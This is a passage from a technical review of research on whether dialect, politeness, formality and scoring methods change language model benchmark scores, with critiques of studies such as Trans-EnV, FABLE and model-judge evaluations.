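The paraphrase would also help interpret the change in overall accuracy. GPT-4o mini's losses on Southern English outnumber its gains by about 610 to 460, which is too lopsided to be chance. But the questions have been public for years, and the model may have seen the original wording in training. If so, any rewording would put it at a disadvantage, even one in standard American English.

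The same paper has a second baseline problem. In its main table, the dialect scores cover only the questions that Multi-VALUE changed, while the Standard English score covers all questions. On MMLU, this makes GPT-4o mini appear to lose 6.1 points in Chicano English. But the 6,772 changed questions were harder than the rest, and the counts in the paper's appendix imply that the model scored only 66.5% on them in Standard English. It scored 65.4% on them in Chicano English, so the real gap was about 1 point.

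### Rewriting with a language model

Grammatical rules take a lot of work to write, and they can't adapt to context. For *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models do the rewriting. GPT-4 first wrote a guideline for each feature, explaining how to tell whether a sentence could take the feature and how to add it. Gemma-2-27B then worked through the guidelines for a variety one at a time. After each change, Llama-3.3-70B checked whether the meaning had stayed the same, and changes that failed the check did not count.

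Lee and colleagues converted six benchmarks into 38 varieties in this way. Eighteen are dialects based on eWAVE, such as Irish, Appalachian and Australian English. The other 20 imitate learners of English from ten native-language backgrounds at two levels of proficiency, and use simpler words as well as different grammar. The 38 varieties don't include Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan or Singaporean English, so we learn little from them about the countries where borrowed American norms are most likely to cause problems.

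The results for o4-mini, one of the stronger models in the study, are broadly typical.

| Benchmark | Original | Average of 18 dialects | Average of basic-level learner English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 97.0% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.1% | 73.4% | 66.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.4% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 79.4% | 86.0% | 77.3% |
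| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 85.6% | 74.9% | 43.6% |

On the first three benchmarks, o4-mini scored 0.7 to 2.7 points lower in dialect than in the original. On HellaSwag, it scored 6.6 points higher in dialect, which no other model did. Something probably went wrong in the original run, but the result still shows that scores can move by several points for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of a dialect.

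The drop on WinoGrande is much larger, and for learner English it is suspicious. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, but all seven models scored below that on basic-level learner English. If the text were merely hard to understand, their scores should have fallen toward 50%. The rewriting may have removed or reversed the clue that decides the answer, or left the models unable to choose either option. The paper's headline loss of 46.3% for learner English also seems to come from this benchmark.

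The GSM8K results suggest a similar problem. Six of the seven models scored between 91% and 96% on the original questions, and between about 75% and 77% on the versions in basic-level learner English. Roughly a fifth of the questions had probably lost information needed to reach the official answer, since models from different companies are unlikely to misunderstand learner English to almost exactly the same degree.

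In a published example of how this can happen, one rule changes "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" to "Joe has twice as many car as Robert", which is easy to understand. A second rule then removes both uses of "as", leaving "Joe has twice many car Robert". A patient reader might work out the meaning, but a few more edits like these would make a word problem unsolvable.

Lee and colleagues checked for lost meaning. Three annotators approved 23 of 25 samples from the rewriting model, but in a larger test of the automatic checker, only 83.6% of the changes it accepted had kept the original meaning. Most questions went through two or three changes. If errors were independent, about 30% of questions with two accepted changes would have at least one error in meaning (1 − 0.836² = 0.30). Many such errors would not affect the answer, but the true loss from dialect is probably smaller than the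 scores suggest. The annotators also had "academic-level English proficiency", so they could judge meaning but not whether the samples matched how a Newfoundlander or a Turkish beginner would write.

### Eight to 14 points

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*. They gave a language model written instructions for 11 grammatical features and had it convert 2,850 MMLU questions into African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities, and from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science. Its accuracy on a set of logic puzzles fell by only 1.8 points.

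The model also wrote simpler explanations for the African American English questions. Their readability score rose from 40.5 to 48.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier to read. Nobody had asked for simpler language, and whether it is condescending or helpful depends on the reader.

The conversion had better human validation than most. African American English speakers rated its realism 7.97 out of 10 and preferred it to an earlier converter about three-quarters of the time. But they judged sentences that GPT-4 had written for the purpose, not exam questions. To check for lost meaning, Zhou and colleagues converted questions back into Standard English and found that 93.7% matched the originals.

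Lost meaning in the other 6.3% of questions can't account for a 14-point fall, even if all of them became unanswerable. However, a model may repair a garbled question while converting it back, so the test could miss some damage. The same dialect lowered GPT-4o mini's score on MMLU by only 1.8 points in Pan and colleagues' study and 1.2 points in Lee and colleagues' study. GPT-4 Turbo is a different model, but it seems unlikely to be that much worse at understanding the dialect, so the conversion itself is a more likely source of the difference.

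### African American English and West African Pidgin

In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the same 100 factual questions. One is about what, besides drought, is bringing the Amazon close to a tipping point. The Standard English version has "one other factor that is pushing the Amazon rainforest", the African American English version has "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest", and the West African Pidgin version has "wetin na one other factor dat na pushin' di amazon rainforest". An online tool produced the African American English version, a translation model produced the Pidgin version, and a speaker reviewed both.

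| Model | Errors in Standard English | Errors in African American English | Errors in West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| Grok 2 | 56 | 55 | 69 |

None of the differences for African American English was significant. For Pidgin, the increases were significant for GPT-4o mini (*p* = 0.032) and Grok 2 (*p* = 0.007), but only Grok 2's would remain significant after correction for the six comparisons. The test treated each model's Standard English error rate as exactly known, although it was estimated from only 100 questions. A paired test on the individual questions would have been more suitable.

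The error rates in Standard English are high partly because the questions come from a reading test and Coggins and colleagues left out the passages that contain the answers, and partly because some of the official answers are out of date.

The Pidgin result doesn't show how models handle Nigerian English. Linguists often treat English-based pidgins and creoles as separate languages, and Lee and colleagues excluded them for that reason. One model mistook the Pidgin interjection "Chai" for a scientist's name, an error caused by an unfamiliar word rather than a variant of English grammar.

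### Does more dialect grammar make better dialect?

Adding more dialect features tends to lower scores further. Lin and colleagues applied Multi-VALUE's African American English rules to ReDial's Standard English questions at increasing densities, and the loss generally grew. The combined loss from several features can also exceed the sum of their separate losses. In 4,452 questions where Pan and colleagues could apply three common rules of Singaporean English, the rules lowered scores by 0.49, 0.34 and 0.38 points when applied separately, a total of 1.21, and by 2.00 points when applied together.

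But text with more dialect features isn't necessarily more like what people write. Evidence comes from *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, July 2026), an attempt to make small open models write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English. The researchers first trained three models on 18 varieties from the International Corpus of English, then compared several further training methods. Two of these methods rewarded the model for using eWAVE features while keeping the meaning.

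In a three-way comparison of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the method that produced the highest density of eWAVE features, according to the automatic detector used in training, seemed the least dialectal to people familiar with each variety. There were only two judges per variety and their agreement was modest, but using a separate language model as the judge gave the same result for all three varieties. Painter and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to eWAVE, which lists features that linguists have found in a variety rather than the ones that make writing sound as if it comes from there.

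A model that Painter and colleagues trained for Indian English wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". The progressive "am understanding" is a documented feature of Indian English, but text that uses it at every opportunity would be a caricature. They warn that Multi-VALUE's conversions can introduce stereotypes and overgeneralised patterns. Their introduction illustrates Indian English with "kindly do the needful" and "prepone", vocabulary and phrasing that grammatical rules would mostly miss.

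Stereotyped text may overstate how much worse models do for real users, who don't write that way. It may also leave out the expressions that distinguish those users' requests.

*DiaLLM* also shows that recent small models can still have large gaps. Before any of this training, the three models scored 10 to 12 points lower on VALUE, a set of language tasks converted by rule into African American English, than on the standard version. Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% on the standard version and 56.1% on VALUE. After training on the corpus and then on ordinary instructions, with no training aimed at African American English, it scored 64.0% on the standard version and 65.6% on VALUE. A 12-point gap is therefore not a fixed property of the model or the dialect.

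### Human-written against machine-made

African American English is the one variety that appears in nearly all these studies, so it offers the best comparison of methods.

| Study | Who or what produced the text | Model and test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Speakers | GPT-4o, reasoning | 11.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Speakers | o1-preview, reasoning | 2.6 |
| Pan and colleagues | Grammatical rules | GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 1.8 |
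| Lee and colleagues | Language model with eWAVE guidelines | GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 1.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Language model with 11 grammatical features | GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 7.6 to 14.2 |
| Coggins and colleagues | Online tool | GPT-4o mini, factual questions | 3 (not significant) |

The models and questions differ too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the method. Lin and colleagues tested that effect more directly by running five models on both human-written and rule-based versions of ReDial. For every model except Phi-3-Mini, even the densest rule-based text generally lowered accuracy much less than the human-written text did.

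Pan and colleagues think this means their own results may underestimate the problem, and they may be right. Speakers use phrases and conventions that aren't in any list of rules. Lin and colleagues found that some of the best markers of the human-written prompts were ordinary words such as "up", as in "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". But "wrap it up" is also more casual and less precise than the original instruction. The speakers changed the grammar, register, length and occasionally the content of the questions, while the rules changed mainly the grammar. The extra loss could come from any of these changes. Researchers could test this by asking the same writers for a second version in casual Standard English.

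### Is the gap large enough to explain a tone effect?

Changing a prompt's tone often shifts scores by only 1 or 2 points in ordinary tests, although a few models have shown spreads of 11 or 12. Most of the more credible dialect gaps are roughly 1 to 7 points when the entire question changes.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of polite prompts and 10% of rude ones are in another variety of English. o1-preview's 2.6-point gap on ReDial would then create a false tone effect of about 1.6 points (0.6 × 2.6), and the average ReDial gap of 6.8 points would create one of about 4.1 points. Dialect could therefore produce effects as large as many published tone effects when a study compares entire prompts from different groups of users.

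Most tone experiments, however, keep the question in Standard English and change only the text around it, so the effect of a single dialect feature is a better guide than the effect of a full conversion. The individual grammatical rules that significantly lowered accuracy did so by 0.3 to 3.1 points each, averaged over Pan and colleagues' three models and three benchmarks. Replacing "you" with "y'all" lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and leaving out "is" before a noun phrase lowered it by 1.0.

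If every polite wrapper had one such feature and no rude wrapper did, the false effect would be between 0.3 and 3.1 points. If only one in three polite wrappers had it, as with "kindly" in Dobariya and Kumar's very polite set, the range would be 0.1 to 1.0 points. These figures are probably too high, because they exclude the rules that had no significant effect and were measured without a paraphrase control. They also come from changes within the question itself, where unfamiliar grammar can obscure the task, while a wrapper is easier for a model to ignore.

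A wrapper could have a larger effect if the model used it to infer who was writing. Claude 3 Sonnet's 25-point gap came from an explicit label in the system prompt, not from any difficulty with the questions. A word like "kindly" is a much weaker clue, but the example shows that how much a dialect marker hurts performance doesn't always depend on how hard it is to understand.

A dialect confound is therefore large enough to take seriously for the small tone effects that are most common, but only if nearly all the wrappers in one condition share a marker that the other condition lacks. It is unlikely to explain differences of 11 or 12 points. These estimates mostly concern grammar, because eWAVE records grammatical features. None of these studies measured how much accuracy changes when only "please" is replaced with "kindly" or "abeg".

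## Is it the dialect, or the formality, fluency and content of the prompt?

Most prompts labelled polite, informal or non-native differ from their comparison prompts in several ways at once. They may also contain less detail, ask more questions or specify the answer less clearly. Several studies from 2026 try to separate these features, or report enough for readers to see which ones changed together. When researchers have isolated formality or courtesy, the effect on accuracy has usually been small or inconsistent. Layout, missing information and changes in what the prompt asks for have often mattered more.

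These features also change together in ordinary use. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Politeness markers became less common, and users became less explicit about what they wanted the model to do. The drop in explicitness was the largest change in the study, at 14.9 percentage points. A researcher who sorted these prompts into polite and impolite could end up comparing explicit requests with vague ones.

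Register can be separated from dialect. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) gave nine models further training on Québec French, keeping the amount of text the same but varying how much of it was formal. On a test of Québec French, training on formal text produced scores 5.3 points higher on average than training on informal text. Informal text lowered scores in eight of the nine models, so a researcher who had collected only informal text might have concluded that training on the dialect doesn't help. The studies below vary the prompt instead of the training text.

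### Fluency in five parts

FABLE, a dataset that Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) introduced in *Lost in Translation*, is a detailed attempt to break fluency into parts. They started with real requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as drafting an email or summarising a text. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then translated each request into English at set levels of skill on five dimensions:

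- content (relevant and well-developed ideas)
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use (grammar and sentence structure)
- mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitalisation)

Each dimension has four levels, from very poor to excellent. Each request has up to 14 versions, ten with random combinations of levels and four with the same level on every dimension. The full dataset has 190,911 versions. One lowest-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while the high-level version of the same request has "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

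Zhou, Lin and Jurgens gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models and had another model rate the responses from 1 to 5. Response quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each step up on one dimension, and rose most for content and mechanics. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.21 points. If the effects of the steps add up, moving from the lowest to the highest level on all four dimensions in this analysis would raise quality by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points.

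The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses, but they did mirror broader qualities of the prompt. Requests that were better organised and used richer vocabulary received responses that scored higher on organisation and vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an email because they struggle to organise their English may therefore get a less organised email. The finding about mistakes covers all 34 models, but the finding about mirroring comes from only three.

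FABLE separates the dimensions less cleanly than its design suggests. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens left organisation out of the main analysis because it overlapped too much with the other variables. Its variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²), was above 5, which means that the other variables predicted more than 80% of the variation in organisation (*R*² > 0.8). The levels that the translator aimed for were combined mostly at random and wouldn't overlap that much, so the analysis apparently used a model's ratings of the finished prompts instead.

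The prompts also differ in content. Each request has at most 14 versions, so fewer than a third of the 5,000 sampled prompts would have another version of the same request in the sample. The main analysis therefore mostly compares different requests, and a detailed request may get a better response than a vague one regardless of the writer's fluency.

For a closer comparison, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens paired Chinese requests with similar meanings and translated the two members of each pair at different levels. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better responses from the three models in this analysis. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses. Rule-based dialect conversion mainly changes grammar, yet the evidence in FABLE that better grammar helps is weak.

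FABLE's rubric comes from teaching English as a second language, so a fluent Nigerian or Singaporean writer could get a low grammar score for following local norms. A model also wrote all the prompts. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens caution that the effects may differ for people whose first language isn't Chinese. Reusens and colleagues collected prompts from real native and non-native writers and found only small gaps in accuracy.

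### Courtesy or more questions?

Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, examined how people talk to a cooking assistant. They began with 30 typed conversations in which native English speakers from Britain and the United States followed a recipe with help from a person playing the assistant. They counted features such as thanks, "please", compliments and questions, then sorted the users into four groups. The largest group, 16 "hyperefficient" users, often just typed "next". The "hyperpolite" group had one member, who thanked and praised the assistant but never wrote "please".

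The researchers turned these groups into profiles, added an impolite one, and had a language model play users with each profile. This produced 18,000 simulated conversations, 200 for each combination of five profiles, six recipes and three assistant models. The table shows the assistant's average number of words per recipe step.

| User profile | DeepSeek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
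| Engagement-seeking | 76.9 | 69.8 | 57.5 |
| Hyperpolite | 69.9 | 67.9 | 53.0 |
| Impolite | 66.2 | 63.2 | 44.4 |
| Polite and engaged | 50.2 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Hyperefficient | 42.6 | 42.8 | 30.3 |

Engagement-seeking users received replies with 63% to 89% more words and 21% to 38% more pieces of information than hyperefficient users. But politer users didn't always receive longer replies. The polite and engaged group used "please" most in the original conversations, yet simulated users based on this group received shorter replies than simulated impolite users.

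The number of questions is a likely explanation. Engagement-seeking users ask many questions, while hyperefficient users ask few, and the simulated users could ask up to two per step. If every question got a 43-word answer whatever its tone, a user who asked 1.8 questions per step would receive about 77 words, while one who asked a single question would receive 43, which would reproduce DeepSeek's entire gap. The kind of question may also matter, since some were about the history or science of a dish and could need more explanation than "How deep should the scoring be?"

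Elsweiler and colleagues adjusted for the recipe and the assistant model but not for the number of questions, so their results describe whole conversational styles rather than courtesy alone. The results are useful for estimating what different users will receive, but much less so for deciding whether to add "please" to a prompt.

The profiles also combine British and American users, although the two groups use "please" differently in office emails. A polite cook in Nairobi or Delhi might fit none of these profiles.

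### Phrasing associated with women

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took more care to keep the task the same. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version had features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version removed these features. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task.

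Across four models, the first version generally led to plainer, less formal writing. Word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails. The first version's prompts had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers, but the responses were no more polite, so models evidently don't copy every aspect of a user's style.

The researchers argue that mirroring can't explain the differences, because properties of the prompt predicted at most 34% of the variation in the corresponding property of the response, and only 3.7% for formality in emails. But a low percentage doesn't rule out mirroring. Suppose the two phrasings produce emails whose formality differs by 0.4 standard deviations, and that mirroring causes the whole difference. With equal numbers of each, phrasing would still account for only about 4% of the total variation, because most of it comes from other sources, such as the subject of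 the email. It would be more informative to measure how much the difference shrinks after adjusting for the formality of the prompt.

Some of the difference may also come from small changes to the request. In the paper's main example, "Compose an email" becomes "Let's compose an email together". GPT-4 responded to the second version with an offer of help and a short introduction before the draft. If the formality score covers the whole response, this chatty opening would lower the score even if the email itself were equally formal.

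Van Koevering and Field also told the models to sign the document with a man's or a woman's name. The name had virtually no effect, while the phrasing still had one. The researchers suggest that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender, but the result seems to fit better with models responding directly to the wording. If a model wrote more plainly because it had inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had at least some of the same effect. However, developers may have trained models to ignore names more than phrasing.

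### Formality, layout and commands

Formal prompts often have a different layout from casual ones. For *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Huang and Lee asked models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, using details such as age, education and political party. One prompt described each person in casual sentences. Another, in the style of a formal survey record, generally raised the predictions' agreement with people's real answers.

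The formal prompt also presented the details as a list and switched from "you" to the third person, so Huang and Lee "do not attribute their effects to register alone". In a follow-up, they tested each layout with each kind of wording. For the question on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the full rewrite raised GPT-5.4-mini's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, by 0.125. The list accounted for 0.102 of this and the formal wording for 0.023. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the list raised kappa by 0.063 and the formal wording lowered it by 0.014. Wording had no clear effect on agreement for any model or question.

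Formal wording did move Claude's overall distribution of answers on federal oversight further from the real one, while the list moved it closer. A feature that has little effect on one measure can therefore have a noticeable effect on another.

In a test of a drug-discovery assistant at AstraZeneca, the most formal questions scored lowest, but this apparent effect of formality came from failed runs. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, started with 20 questions and had a model write four more versions of each, from very formal to very informal. They used 30 of the 100 questions to calibrate their scoring and tested formality on the other 70.

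However, nine runs had failed because the assistant reached its limit on steps or a content filter blocked the request. Four of the five runs that reached the limit came from the same question at different levels of formality, so the question probably caused those failures, not its phrasing. Without the nine failures, average completeness showed no clear trend, ranging from 0.67 to 0.77 across the levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

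This is only weak evidence that formality has no effect, because each level had 9 to 15 questions left. The reported scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.31. With 12 questions at each of two levels, the mean scores would have to differ by about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A larger experiment found that casual wording does reduce accuracy. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), Hu, Segura and colleagues had a model rewrite test questions as people might say them aloud. Across five small models and six benchmarks, conversational rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and rewrites in the style of a prepared talk lowered it by about 2.5. These figures changed little when the researchers kept only the rewrites that a language model judged to preserve the original question.

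The conversational versions also departed further from the original wording, so the extra loss may not come from casualness itself. Compressing the questions reduced accuracy much more, by about 24% relative to the original. The drop was 15% when the researchers excluded rewrites that no longer asked the same question, so a good part of the apparent effect of style came from changed content.

Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, had a model translate the standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from English into Mandarin, French and Spanish. When Mason removed single instructions from the English prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the set as a whole less well. In Spanish, removing an instruction often made it follow the set better. Mason's explanation is that commands carry a different social force in different languages.

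To test this, Mason rewrote one instruction from a command into a list of what was disabled and what was required. Differences between languages in how well models followed it fell by 81% (*p* = 0.045), mostly because of Haiku. The reduction was larger than for any of the 21 unchanged instructions, but with only 21 comparisons, the lowest possible *p*-value was 1/22, or 0.045.

The rewrite also replaced a conditional instruction with an explicit list, so it may have helped by being clearer. Another of Mason's analyses supports that interpretation. It groups plain commands such as "Do X" with declarative instructions, and this group varied much less between languages than conditional instructions such as "When X, do Y not Z". If commands were the problem, "Do X" should have varied a lot too. Mason suggests that regional varieties of one language may also differ in how they express authority,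 but does not test this.

### What could cause the differences?

There are at least four plausible explanations for why a change of dialect, tone or register affects a model's output. More than one may be true, but they predict different results.

The first is **unfamiliar wording**. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood. For a text of *N* tokens,

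perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. A higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to that model.

*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed that prompts with lower perplexity work better. On a news classification task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for OPT-175B. On film reviews, however, higher perplexity went with slightly better performance. Even the news result is hard to attribute to low perplexity alone. Accuracy was 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?", but the second question also makes it clearer that the answer should be a label.

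Later evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the answer. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), which covers 120 tasks, reports that rewording a prompt could improve performance even after controlling for length, vocabulary variety and closeness to the training data. Hu and colleagues found that the damage from an edit depended mainly on how many of the question's original tokens survived (*r* = 0.79), while adding new tokens around them did less harm. This matters for tone experiments because a wrapper leaves the whole question intact.

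If unfamiliarity is the cause, an odd phrase in Standard English should lower a model's performance as much as an equally unpredictable phrase in another dialect. Lin and colleagues tested roughly this, and two of the models still did worse on the dialect. This is evidence against perplexity as a complete explanation, although register may also have contributed.

The model may also be responding to the user's inferred identity. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes implicit personalisation, in which a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and adapts its response. A stated background can affect the response, as Claude 3 Sonnet's reaction to Reusens and colleagues' labels showed, but Van Koevering and Field's experiment with names suggests that even an explicit cue can have no effect.

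An experimenter could test whether the gap in scores comes from the writer's apparent identity or from unfamiliar wording by varying the wording and the stated background separately. If identity is the cause, describing the writer of a Standard English prompt as Nigerian should affect the score in much the same way as writing the prompt in Nigerian English, and describing the writer of the Nigerian English prompt as American should reduce the gap. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, neither description should matter.

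A model might also infer the situation rather than the person. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked models to choose between countries while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The task affected models' preferences far more than paraphrasing did. But as the researchers point out, naming a task also sets the register, audience and point of view, so the experiment can't show which of these was responsible.

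Style matching, in which a model copies the style of the prompt, would explain why people who write plainly receive plain responses. FABLE supports it for vocabulary and organisation, but the evidence on spelling, grammar and politeness suggests that models match only some features. Style matching should have a clear effect on emails and essays but almost none when the answer is a single letter. Telling the model who will read the document and how formal it should be should also remove most of the difference, though this wouldn't help if the model had misunderstood the question.

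The remaining explanation is **changed instructions**: the two prompts ask for different things. It has the most direct support in the studies described here. Some of Razavi and colleagues' paraphrases changed the question, Yin and colleagues varied the instruction on answer format along with politeness, and simulated cooks with different manners asked different numbers of questions. If this is the cause, the gap should disappear when every prompt states the same task and answer format equally clearly, even if tone and dialect differ. Changing the task or format should also change the score when the tone stays the same. For example, an experimenter could compare two polite prompts, "Please give only the number of the answer", which requires that format, and "Please feel free to give the number of the answer", which makes it optional.

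## Can the scoring create the difference?

A model's score can change between two prompts even if its answers are equally good, because the scorer may handle them differently. For example, the model might give a chatty reply to a polite prompt and a single letter to a rude one. If the scorer parses single letters more reliably, rudeness would appear to improve accuracy.

### Three ways to score an answer

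Exact matching compares the model's answer with a stored correct one. A softer version gives partial credit for shared words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Fifty years" when the stored answer is "50 years". The answer is correct, but it scores only 0.5 under the softer version because one of its two words matches, and exact matching would give it zero.

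Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted options, such as A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as the model's choice, so it doesn't use a written answer. A common version uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. The model's reply might start with a word that isn't an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with the wrong letter, as in "A possible answer could be C".

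The scorer produces a number even when none of the options is a likely reply. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models read an exam question and predict how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B was almost certain to write "A", because it answered the exam question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The scorer rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, so they looked like an ordinary forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at ranking which questions the reader would get right.

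The third method is a model judge, a language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right. It would probably accept "Fifty years", but its verdicts can depend on how its own instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge prompts with the same meaning but different wording led to the same majority verdict on only 8 of 10 questions for one judge and 7 of 10 for another.

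A small difference in how often the scorer misses correct answers can create an apparent tone effect. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in every tone, but the scorer misses 5% of its correct answers after polite prompts and 1% after rude ones. Measured accuracy would be 76% (0.95 × 80%) for polite prompts and 79.2% (0.99 × 80%) for rude ones, a false advantage of 3.2 percentage points for rudeness.

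### How much sensitivity disappears with better scoring?

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the results with the usual automatic methods, where these existed, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

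Model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings from pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order. Each row compares the two methods on the same set of models.

| Benchmark | Usual automatic scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
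| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is strong evidence that poor scoring can produce most of the sensitivity in an experiment. But the improvement on the multiple-choice tests (the first three rows) doesn't necessarily come from using a judge. Switching from log-likelihood scoring to a judge also changed what was scored, from probabilities to a written answer. One template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", and a model that obeys will start with "I" rather than a letter.

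Reading the written answer may account for much of the gain. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the question than first-token probabilities when the two disagreed. On MATH, the automatic scorer, which can recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, was already as stable as the judge.

Some sensitivity remained after careful scoring. Three students marked 3,600 answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences. Average scores can stay steady despite such changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as Meincke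 and colleagues found with "please" and "I order you".

The choice of judge occasionally mattered too. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2 points across templates when it marked its own answers, but only 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini marked them. The two judges gave nearly identical results for the other six models. Still, a 2-point variation is as large as many published tone effects.

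All the templates are in Standard English, and none is rude. GPT-4o wrote them by paraphrasing the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates are plain instructions with different layouts and option labels. The NarrativeQA templates, which introduce questions about stories, vary more in register. One imitates a legal deposition, and another begins "You're reading a gritty tale from the backstreets of the city". The reassuring result therefore applies to layout, paraphrase and some playful changes of register, but not to insults, threats or dialect.

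### Stricter is not the same as better

Tone can also affect a model when it does the scoring. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* compared human scores with those of eight models, which rated how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3. The full set had 3,498 query–passage pairs, and the three largest models scored a 40% sample.

The scoring instructions stayed the same while the wrapper around them varied across five levels of politeness, with three versions of each. One of the rudest wrappers was "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations," and one of the most deferential began "I would be incredibly grateful if you could kindly evaluate". The table shows agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa.

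| Judge | Agreement, neutral wrapper | Change with rudest | Change with most deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
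| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Flash responded to tone in a clear, structured way, and its agreement rose at both extremes. Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement fell by 0.047 because of one of the three deferential wrappers, which alone lowered it from 0.45 to 0.27. An automatic politeness classifier had scored all three wrappers the same, so the cause was probably some detail of that wrapper's wording.

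DeepSeek's higher agreement doesn't mean it judged relevance better. With the neutral wrapper, its scores averaged 0.54 points above the human ones, and both extremes of tone lowered its scores. Suppose humans score three passages 0, 1 and 2, and a lenient judge scores them 1, 2 and 3. The judge ranks the passages correctly but never gives the same score as the humans. If a rude prompt lowers all its scores by one point, agreement becomes perfect, although the judge is no better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

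The study expresses this idea as a formula. Let Δ be the judge's average score with the neutral wrapper minus the human average, and let *D* be the change in the judge's average when the tone changes. The change in the distance between the two averages is

*A* = |Δ + *D*| − |Δ|

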